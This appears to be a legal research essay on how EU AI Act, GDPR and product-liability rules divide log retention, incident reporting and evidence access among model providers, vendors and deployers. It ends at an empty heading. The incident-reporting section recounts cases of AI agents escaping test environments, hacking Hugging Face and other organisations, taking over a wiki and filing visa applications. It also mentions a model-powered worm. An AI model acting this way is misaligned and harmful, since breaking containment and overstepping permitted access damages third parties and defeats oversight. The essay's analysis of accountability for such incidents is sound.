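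The original list of supplied items did not include models, although the open-source exemption already referred to general-purpose ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added "AI model" to the list and made breaches punishable under the Act by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that Parliament's negotiators had provisionally agreed in March to extend the cooperation duties to model providers and to penalise breaches.

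The agreement probably does not have to cover the log of a single output. The vendor is entitled to what it needs to comply, but Article 19 requires it to keep only the logs under its control. It can do that without the model provider's logs, so it does not need them to comply with Article 19.

Other duties give the vendor a better case. Article 20 requires it to investigate the causes immediately when it learns that its system presents a risk, and Article 72 requires it to monitor the product after sale. If the vendor's own log contains a complete CV, correct criteria and an answer that makes no sense, the cause may be an instruction or a filter that only the model provider can check. The vendor could then argue fairly strongly that it needs the model provider's log.

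Schnurr says such agreements may cover log sharing. The supplier could disclose whether it makes logs, and share the relevant ones when the system provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring. But Schnurr would let suppliers refuse requests that do not serve a specific duty under the Act, so that speculative questions do not overwhelm them. By this test, a request about 50 unexplained rejections would be much stronger than a request about one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave the paper's series support or input, and some of them would have to answer such requests. Schnurr's argument about the burden is still reasonable.

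A right of access is of little use if the model provider deletes the log after 30 days. Article 25(4) sets no retention period for suppliers, so the vendor would have to negotiate one, but a vendor with zero data retention (ZDR) has asked the provider not to keep its data. A model provider could well also withhold hidden reasoning or its own system messages by invoking Recital 88, which explains the article and protects suppliers' intellectual property and trade secrets.

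The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic give customers no right to logs during the contract, so both companies may need to offer more to vendors of high-risk systems by December 2027. They could also try to exclude these vendors. An original provider that clearly rules out high-risk use is exempt from the cooperation duty in Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr sensibly thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) too, unless they knew of the use and had accepted it, for example by advertising their product for it.

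If the vendor buys Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, its contract is with AWS, and Article 25(4) does not settle whether AWS has to pass a request on to Anthropic. Schnurr recommends that each company ask its direct supplier, which then asks its own. This is more realistic than expecting a small vendor to identify every company upstream and sign an agreement with each. But every extra company adds delay, and a log kept for 30 days may be deleted before the request reaches the company that holds it.

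The AI Act lets one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, order a company to keep the data and documents the Office needs to check compliance, but only for systems the Office supervises itself. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. If OpenAI sold its own CV screener, the AI Office could probably use this power, but it could not do so for an independent vendor's product.

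### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties in Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards that companies need and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

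If a high-risk system is already on the market before the rules for it take effect, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, one unit supplied before that date is enough to qualify. If a vendor lawfully supplies its screener to a single customer in November 2027, it can still sell the same type and model to new customers in 2029 without meeting the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

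The exemption may not last long for products built on an API. Model providers retire old models, so the vendor will eventually have to replace the one it uses. Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a replacement is a substantial modification. The answer depends partly on whether the system's provider planned for the change in the first conformity assessment. An exempt product may never have had that assessment, so there would be nothing to compare the change with. A new model that noticeably alters candidates' scores ought to count as a significant change in design. Until the Commission or a court confirms this, a vendor could argue that it replaced a component without changing the design.

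### How data protection law limits the logs

A log of CVs contains personal data, so the GDPR applies to it alongside the AI Act. The GDPR requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act does not change these rules, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

For the first six months, the duty to keep logs conflicts with the GDPR only to a limited extent. The GDPR allows companies to process data when the law obliges them to, and people cannot demand the erasure of data that a company has a legal duty to keep. But Article 12 does not list what a CV screener must log, so a data protection officer could reasonably ask why the vendor stores entire CVs when no rule mentions them. If the Act required the vendor to log the request and the answer, the vendor could cite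 that requirement. Instead, it has to justify the choice itself, and a cautious company may store less than an investigator would need.

To keep the records beyond six months, the vendor has to show that a longer period is appropriate under the AI Act or find another justification, such as defending itself against legal claims. Either could support keeping recruitment records for a year or two, but not indefinitely. The vendor can strengthen its case by storing the text under a candidate number, apart from names and contact details, and by limiting who can open it.

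A vendor usually processes CVs on the employer's behalf, so under the GDPR it has to delete or return them when the contract ends. The GDPR makes an exception where EU law requires storage, which should cover logs under Article 19 of the AI Act. If the employer changed vendors on day 60, the old vendor would therefore have to keep those logs, even if the contract required it to delete everything.

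The candidate can also use Article 18 of the GDPR to preserve evidence. If a company no longer needs her data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can ask the company to restrict its use of the data instead of deleting it. If she asked for this when she complained on day 45, the vendor might have to keep her log beyond the six months. She would have to know about the right, and the employer would have to pass her request on to the vendor.

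The Commission has planned joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the two laws fit together, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines could settle much of this by stating whether a high-risk system's log should include the text of requests.

### Unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to give companies more detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as an international standard with common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. prEN 18229-1 comes from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

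*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers.

In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was in its last draft and prEN 18229-1 had only just gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 for the European version of the international standard. If both appear on time, vendors that wait for the final texts will have about six months to make any necessary changes to their products' logging before the duties start.

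The standards may still not specify what a CV screener should log. prEN 18229-1 is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to list the fields that a recruitment product should store. A standard also cannot oblige the model provider to keep its logs when the Act does not.

Commission guidelines could explain the duties further. The amended Article 96 requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include rules on the contents of logs, supplier agreements and the employer's duty to keep logs. It does not require them for Article 19, which sets out the vendor's duty to keep logs. But Articles 19 and 26 both use the phrase "under their control", so explaining it for employers would also help vendors.

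### The duties on days 45 and 200

Suppose day 0 is 10 January 2028 and the vendor's product is not exempt. The candidate complains on 24 February, day 45. The vendor and the employer must both still have any logs under their control. The model provider may lawfully have deleted its copy two weeks earlier, unless it had promised the vendor to keep it.

The complaint does not suspend deletion, because neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) has a rule for records in dispute. But if the complaint gives the employer reason to think the system endangers fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the employer must tell the vendor and the authority and stop using the system. The vendor must then investigate. One wrong rejection might not give the employer such a reason, but a conversion fault that drops pages from hundreds of CVs probably would. The employer or the vendor may also have to report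 a serious incident under Article 73, and the candidate may have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

The six-month minimum retention period ends on 10 July (day 182), and the authority writes on 28 July (day 200). The records on that date are as follows.

| Record | Rule | Day 45 | Day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's automatic logs | Article 19 | Must exist | Must exist only if a longer period is appropriate or another law requires it |
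| Employer's automatic logs | Article 26(6) | Must exist, if under its control | Same as for the vendor's logs |
| Vendor's technical documentation | Article 18 | Must exist | Must exist |
| General documentation of the model | Article 53 | Available to the vendor | Available to the vendor |
| Model provider's log of the request | No retention period | Probably gone | Gone |
| Recruiter's reasons | No express duty | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer |

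Article 21 entitles the authority to see the vendor's logs, but again only those under the vendor's control. If the vendor deleted them on 11 July, it has nothing to hand over. The authority could argue that the deletion was unlawful because a retention period that ends while a complaint is open is not appropriate for a hiring tool. That argument would be strong if the employer had told the vendor about the complaint in February, but weak if the vendor had never heard of it. Even if the authority won and fined the vendor, it would not know whether the licence was in the request.

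## Reporting an incident when the evidence is split

If an authority first hears about the CV screener on day 200, the logs may already be gone. Incident reporting rules can alert the authority much earlier by requiring companies to report certain harms within days. The EU has one such duty for companies that sell high-risk systems, such as the vendor, and another for the makers of the most capable AI models. These companies report to different offices, and neither duty expressly requires them to inform each other.

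### What the vendor must report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) in the country where it occurred. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets three time limits, which run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

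| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The vendor must report before the deadline if it has already established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, it must do so even if it only suspects that the system was the cause. The vendor may send an incomplete report and complete it later, so waiting for the model provider's log does not excuse missing the deadline.

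Wrongly rejecting the candidate would probably not trigger a report. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), companies need to report a breach of fundamental rights obligations only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A single missed licence falls well short of that, and even 300 missed licences might not qualify if the errors affected applicants at random. The errors would be more likely to qualify if the file conversion failed mainly on CVs from one country.

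Someone has to compare many rejections to notice such a pattern. The employer sees only its own candidates, and the vendor may know nothing about their ethnicity. The vendor may also need the employer's records to decide whether the incident is reportable. The Commission accepts indirect causes, such as a doctor's reliance on a wrong image analysis, but excludes harm caused by unexpected user errors. If a recruiter ignored a clear on-screen warning, the vendor might have nothing to report, but the employer may be the only one who knows what the recruiter did.

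### The ban on altering the system

After reporting, the vendor must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In the Commission's draft, alterations include software updates, configuration changes, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

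This rule comes close to an order to preserve evidence, but it has large gaps. Because it concerns alterations that form part of an investigation, it does not clearly stop the vendor's software from deleting old logs on schedule. The vendor may also make an alteration once it has informed the authorities. The most important gap is that the ban applies only to the provider of the high-risk system, so the model provider could retire the model version, remove a hidden instruction or let its 30-day log expire even if the vendor left its own software untouched.

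The vendor must also cooperate with the authority, which under the draft means responding within 24 hours. The vendor could hand over its own log in that time, but it could hardly promise the rest of the record, because the standard contracts set no deadline for the model provider to help.

### The employer's 24 hours

An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the vendor, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the vendor does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes on the vendor's duties and must report and investigate the incident itself.

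This ensures that somebody reports, but it may leave the investigation to the company with the fewest records. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the employer could still describe the rejections in an initial report, but it could not find out whether the file conversion had dropped pages unless it had already exported the logs. The draft's chain of notices also leaves out the model provider, with which the employer usually has no contract.

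### A draft with a disputed start date

The Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft in September and took comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* after the July 2026 amendment that no final version had appeared. Latvia's central bank also lists the document as a draft. Some lists in the draft still end in placeholders, including the one that explains when an employer counts as unable to reach its vendor. The 24-hour limits are therefore proposals for how to read the Act. Planning around them would be cautious, but companies are not legally bound to do so.

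Sources also disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page gives 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced the consultation, gave August 2026. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the same start dates as for the logging duties, which means 2 December 2027 for recruitment.

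The amendment's wording somewhat supports the earlier date. As published on EUR-Lex, the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed sections. A CV-screening vendor therefore very probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027, so Latvijas Banka's dates are right in practice. The exemption for systems already on the market by then covers both incident reporting and the logging rules.

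### What the model provider must report

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has published a separate reporting template for it.

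The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models, so the Commission relies on its guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to specify what model providers should report. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI is a signatory. Under Commitment 9, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They also commit to keeping their incident documentation for at least five years.

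Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also uses a wider category, near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to reassess their safety framework. A model provider that follows the Code should therefore have some internal record of events too small to report, though outsiders may never see it.

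| | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories of the Code |
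| Express duty to inform the other company | None | None |
| Start date | In practice, 2 December 2027 for recruitment | 2 August 2025 |

The two reporting channels meet at the AI Office for high-risk systems that it supervises itself, such as a CV screener sold by OpenAI. Under the amended Article 75, the provider of such a system reports incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. An independent vendor would report to its national authority even if its product used the same model.

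### A fault that begins in the model

Suppose vendors in Ireland, Poland and Spain build CV screeners on the same model and sell them to hospitals in their own countries. On 10 January 2028, day 0, the model provider releases an update that makes the model often miss nursing licences issued outside the EU. The screeners mark hundreds of foreign-trained nurses as unlicensed. If most of them belong to ethnic minorities, the errors could well amount to large-scale discrimination.

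A Polish hospital notices the pattern on day 60 and informs its vendor and the Polish authority the next day. The vendor finds complete CVs and correct criteria in its logs, followed by answers that no licence exists. This makes a link reasonably likely, so the vendor has to report by day 76. But it cannot explain why the answers went wrong in January, and by now the model provider's ordinary logs go back only to about day 31.

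Article 73 does not require the vendor to inform the model provider. The vendor may well complain to the provider anyway, and if it doesn't, the AI Office can still learn of the incident, because the Polish authority must immediately notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office. But Article 73 does not oblige the Commission to contact the model provider or warn the vendors in Ireland and Spain. The draft guidance covers the Commission's own role in a single line about an alert system for market authorities.

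The two-day reporting limit for widespread infringements may not help much. One part of the definition requires the same operator to have committed the infringement in at least three EU countries, and each vendor sells in only one. Another part covers a single act that harms people in several countries, which might include the model provider's update. Even then, the deadline applies to the vendors, and each of them sees only the problems in its own country.

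The model provider might instead find the fault first, for example in its own tests on day 20. It would know that the model misreads foreign licences, but not that any hospital had rejected a nurse because of it. Without evidence of harm, it could reasonably decide that it had no serious incident to report. It could also correct the model without telling customers which past answers to check. When the Polish vendor reran the January requests on day 61, the corrected model would find the licences, so the vendor would be unable to reproduce the fault even though no one had tried to hide it.

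Other EU laws have a similar mismatch. Chatzitheodorou's *Four clocks, one incident* describes data centres that host software for medical devices. The data centre is often the first to know about an incident and describe it, but it has no duties under the product and patient-safety rules that apply to its customers. The paper also warns that the first filing may become the official account against which authorities judge all later ones. A vendor therefore has good reason to separate what its logs prove from what it suspects about the model, especially if it has only 15 days to report.

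### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This should have been an easy case for reporting law because OpenAI had both developed the models and run the test, so it held most of the evidence about what they had done. Hugging Face could examine the traces on its own systems.

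Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI informed the public and the AI Office about the incident, published a technical report and allowed a third-party investigation. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation of such incidents. The voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

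Fischer and Presta write that the Commission's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, instead describes a request for information, in which the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Since the accounts differ, it is safer not to assume that a formal investigation has begun.

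It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta, who cite that article, identify the definition of a serious incident as the weak point. The attack did not lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, breach fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

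The case for a duty to report therefore depends heavily on the Commission's interpretation and on the Code of Practice, which explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Until a court decided otherwise, a developer that had not signed the Code could reasonably argue that the Act itself did not require it to report a similar attack.

The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI that is not yet on the market or in service, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption works when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a less cooperative company might have relied on this exemption.

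OpenAI also reported an incident even harder to fit into the definition. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their messages. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report, but Hennis found no clear legal basis for requiring one. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". The Code may have made filing easier because it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

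A report to a regulator may not reach the people affected. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public. An organisation that does not know an AI agent was involved cannot ask the agent's operator to preserve the relevant records, and a month is long enough for a typical log to expire.

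### California and New York

The main US reporting duties come from state law. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours. Fischer and Presta report that it defines these incidents in essentially the same way as California's law, as does Illinois's SB 315, which has the same deadline and starting date as the New York law.

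The California and New York laws require the company that develops the frontier model to report, but not deployers such as an employer or vendor that only uses the model through an API. A US hospital that discovered the faulty nurse rejections would not have to tell either state's AI incident authority or the model provider. SB 53 also allows members of the public to report, but does not require them to.

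The definition would exclude the nurses in any case. SB 53 mainly covers harm from catastrophic risks and events, such as stolen model weights or loss of control, that lead to death or injury. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The state laws have shorter deadlines than a customer might expect, but no publicly known escape by an AI agent has clearly triggered them.

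In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that an official is now designing a process for these reports and that three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents. However, no federal statute clearly imposes the duty to disclose, and the announcement addressed AI developers, not companies that use their models.

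In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus on the most advanced developers misses a large part of the risk. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. By early 2026, people had also deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. If one of these tools causes harm with an open-weight model on a company's own server, the developer may never hear about it, so a report from the user may be the only warning.

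### What investigators need and what reports contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the model's training data. Contextual factors include malicious instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads. Cognitive factors include a misunderstanding of the user's request. To find out which factors caused an incident, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that both developers and deployers keep such material and make it available to investigators on request.

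In the nurses' case, the vendors have the requests and answers, while the model provider knows what it changed in the January update. An investigator with only the vendors' records could prove that the model had overlooked the licences, but might wrongly blame the layout of the CVs. The model provider's documentation alone would show the update but not whom it had harmed.

Official reports include only some of this evidence. Article 73 does not list what a report must contain or require the vendor to attach its logs. The Commission's draft template has a field for other incident reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes this field as a way to refer to parallel reports under sector-specific laws. It could help a bank link its AI report to its report to a financial regulator, but it would not by itself show that three vendors' reports concerned the same model.

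Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to reporting more, including the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, and a root cause analysis with the relevant inputs and outputs. But they report these to the best of their knowledge, so a model provider that stored no text under zero data retention (ZDR) could omit the inputs without breaking this commitment. The vendor may have the inputs, but the Code applies to it only if it is also a signatory.

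Public incident databases contain less technical detail. Ezell and colleagues observe that existing incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news reports. An entry might record that Polish hospitals had rejected qualified nurses, but probably not the model version, the prompt or the filter results. Such databases can still help researchers find patterns. If newspapers in Ireland and Spain reported similar rejections, they might suspect a common cause before any of the vendors did.

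GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to identify the agent behind an action. It also recommends mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of the most serious events. These changes would have helped with the Hugging Face attack. They would help the nurses less, because the duties would fall on frontier developers and the vendors and hospitals hold much of the evidence.

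The remaining gaps each correspond to a duty that EU law and the two state laws do not expressly impose.

| Gap | Missing duty |
|---|---|
| A vendor reports a fault to the authority, but the model provider never hears of it | The vendor must send its incident notice to the company that supplied the model |
| A model provider corrects a fault, but customers do not know which past outputs to check | The model provider must notify customers of the fault and the dates it affected |
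| Logs expire while companies decide whether an incident is serious | Every company in the chain must preserve the relevant records from the first credible warning |
| The model changes while the vendor leaves its own system untouched | The model provider must keep the earlier version available for investigation |
| An employer takes over an investigation but has no logs | The vendor must give deployers a usable copy of the logs in advance |
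| Several authorities receive reports about one fault without connecting them | Reports must name the model and version, and authorities must compare them |
| A single wrongful decision never reaches the authorities | Vendors must record smaller incidents and report patterns at regular intervals |
| A US deployer discovers harm that the model's developer cannot see | Deployers must report serious harm, at least to the developer |
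| An outside victim learns too late that an AI agent was involved | The company that ran the agent must promptly notify the victim |

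## How courts, regulators and injured people obtain the records

Incident reports are unlikely to mention an individual rejected job candidate, so she has to obtain the records herself or persuade an authority or a court to obtain them. In the EU she can demand her data and an explanation without suing. In the US she would usually have to sue and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In both places she would start with the employer or the vendor, because the model provider's records are the hardest to reach.

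### Requests that need no lawsuit

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the candidate to a copy of the personal data that the employer holds about her. This includes data that the vendor processes on the employer's behalf, so the employer has to get the vendor's records too. Both the text extracted from her CV and the model's sentence calling her unsuitable are personal data. The employer has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. If she asks on day 45 (24 February 2028), the employer must reply by 24 March, or by 24 May if it takes the extra time. Both dates fall before 10 July, when the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs ends. She could see from the extracted text alone whether the page with her licence had gone missing.

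In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision to the person it affects. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company has to describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company can keep the algorithm secret. If the company believes that the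 explanation contains a trade secret, an authority or a court weighs the interests of both sides.

The duty to explain which data the system used is the part that helps the candidate. She could not learn from a general description of the product whether those data included her licence, so the employer would have to check the vendor's log to answer properly.

This right covers only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, so the employer may reply that a recruiter made the decision. The same court interpreted such decisions broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The candidate could argue convincingly that the score had decided her case if the recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in an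 afternoon, but only weakly if the recruiter had read her CV and written down reasons.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this dispute because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. If a deployer relies on the output of a high-risk system, such as a CV screener, anyone significantly affected by the decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer might answer that the product found no licence and gave her 58 points, that the cut-off was 60, and that a recruiter confirmed the result. She would then know what to dispute. But Article 86 sets no deadline, does not entitle her to the logs, and does not bind the vendor or the model provider.

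Like the duty to report incidents, Article 86 will probably apply to CV screening in practice only from December 2027, and not to products that are exempt because they were already on the market. The GDPR has no such exemption, so a candidate who is unsure whether Article 86 applies should cite both it and the GDPR in one letter.

### What regulators can demand

A data protection authority can order the employer and the companies that process data for it to provide information and access to personal data. Those companies include the vendor and, if it processes the CV text on the vendor's behalf, the model provider. The candidate can complain to the authority free of charge, and this is one of the few routes that could reach all three companies without a lawsuit, but an authority with thousands of complaints may take months to open hers.

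The market surveillance authority can demand the vendor's logs under the AI Act. If it cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Model providers usually keep their ordinary logs for only 30 days, so the procedure works much better for obtaining documentation of a model than the record of one request.

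### When a defective product injures someone

A person physically harmed by an AI product will soon have stronger rights to evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) proposed a correction, which the EU published in May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but a software update that substantially modifies one can bring it under the new rules.

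The rejected candidate cannot rely on the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) for the rejection alone. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Its recitals add that discrimination or a purely financial loss does not by itself create a claim. She would have to prove that the rejection had made her ill, and she has easier routes under employment and data protection law.

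Suppose instead that a hospital uses a triage product that a vendor built on a model API. A patient describes her symptoms on Friday, the product tells her to wait until Monday, and on Saturday she has a stroke. She sues the vendor and presents her medical file and a screenshot of the advice. If these make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

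The court can require evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so the vendor cannot satisfy the order by sending millions of lines of raw log data. Under the recitals, evidence includes new documents that the defendant has to compile from what it holds. The vendor might therefore have to produce a readable timeline of the request, the document searches and the answer. It cannot refuse simply because its prompt is a trade secret, since the court can restrict who sees the prompt.

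The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Article 10 makes this easier through presumptions in five situations, although the vendor can try to rebut each one.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
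| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption could matter most for language models. It requires the patient to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, while many national courts require a high degree of probability. According to the recitals, she does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. If the stored request were run 100 times and the product gave the same dangerous advice in 70 of those runs, a court could reasonably find a defect likely without knowing how the model produced the advice.

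### Does the model count as a component?

Article 9 applies to defendants, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the vendor, she cannot use Article 9 to obtain the model provider's filter results or hidden reasoning. To demand those records under Article 9, she must be able to sue the model provider too.

She very probably can. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that is integrated into or connected with a product. This includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The triage product cannot assess symptoms without the model, and the vendor chose to connect it. The recitals give similar examples, such as a voice assistant that controls other products and the traffic data in a navigation system.

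A model provider has two reasonable objections. The directive's recitals name providers of AI systems as manufacturers but do not mention providers of general-purpose models. They also exclude information as such from the definition of a product, so the provider could say that it had supplied only text. But the patient's complaint is about software that generated unsafe advice, and the directive covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. No court can have settled the question yet, because the directive does not cover products placed on the market before 9 December 2026.

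To win against the model provider, the patient would have to establish, with the help of the presumptions if they apply, that the model itself was defective and made the product defective. The provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions, such as a system prompt that discouraged the model from recommending emergency care. To prove this, the provider needs the prompt. With default settings it has probably deleted its copy, and under zero data retention (ZDR) it never stored one, so it would have to get the prompt from the vendor, which has reason to blame the model.

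If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. A clause in the vendor's contract that limits liability to 12 months' fees does not bind her, although it may affect how the two companies later split the compensation between them. The directive therefore gives model providers a reason to keep records, which their standard contracts do not.

### If a company has lawfully deleted the log

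If the vendor deleted the log on schedule, before it knew of the patient's claim, the log was not at its disposal when the court ordered disclosure, so the presumption for failing to disclose evidence probably does not apply. The patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months, so she could sue in time and still find that the vendor had lawfully deleted them two years earlier.

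An injured person would have a stronger claim if the vendor had never built a log, because the recitals say that a product without a legally required logging function breaks a mandatory safety rule, and a court would then presume a defect. For a triage product that counts as a medical device, the logging rules start in August 2028. The outcome is less clear if the product could log but the vendor deleted the data after two months instead of the required six. The vendor would have broken the AI Act, but a court might decide that the retention rule governs the company's conduct and not the product's safety.

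A missing log could also help the patient show that proof is excessively difficult. But she would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as her screenshot, similar complaints from other patients or repeated tests of the same model version. Deleting the log can hurt the vendor too, because it may then have no evidence to rebut a presumption. Deleting it after the patient's first letter would look much worse, though the directive leaves penalties for destroying evidence to national law.

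### The New York Times preservation order

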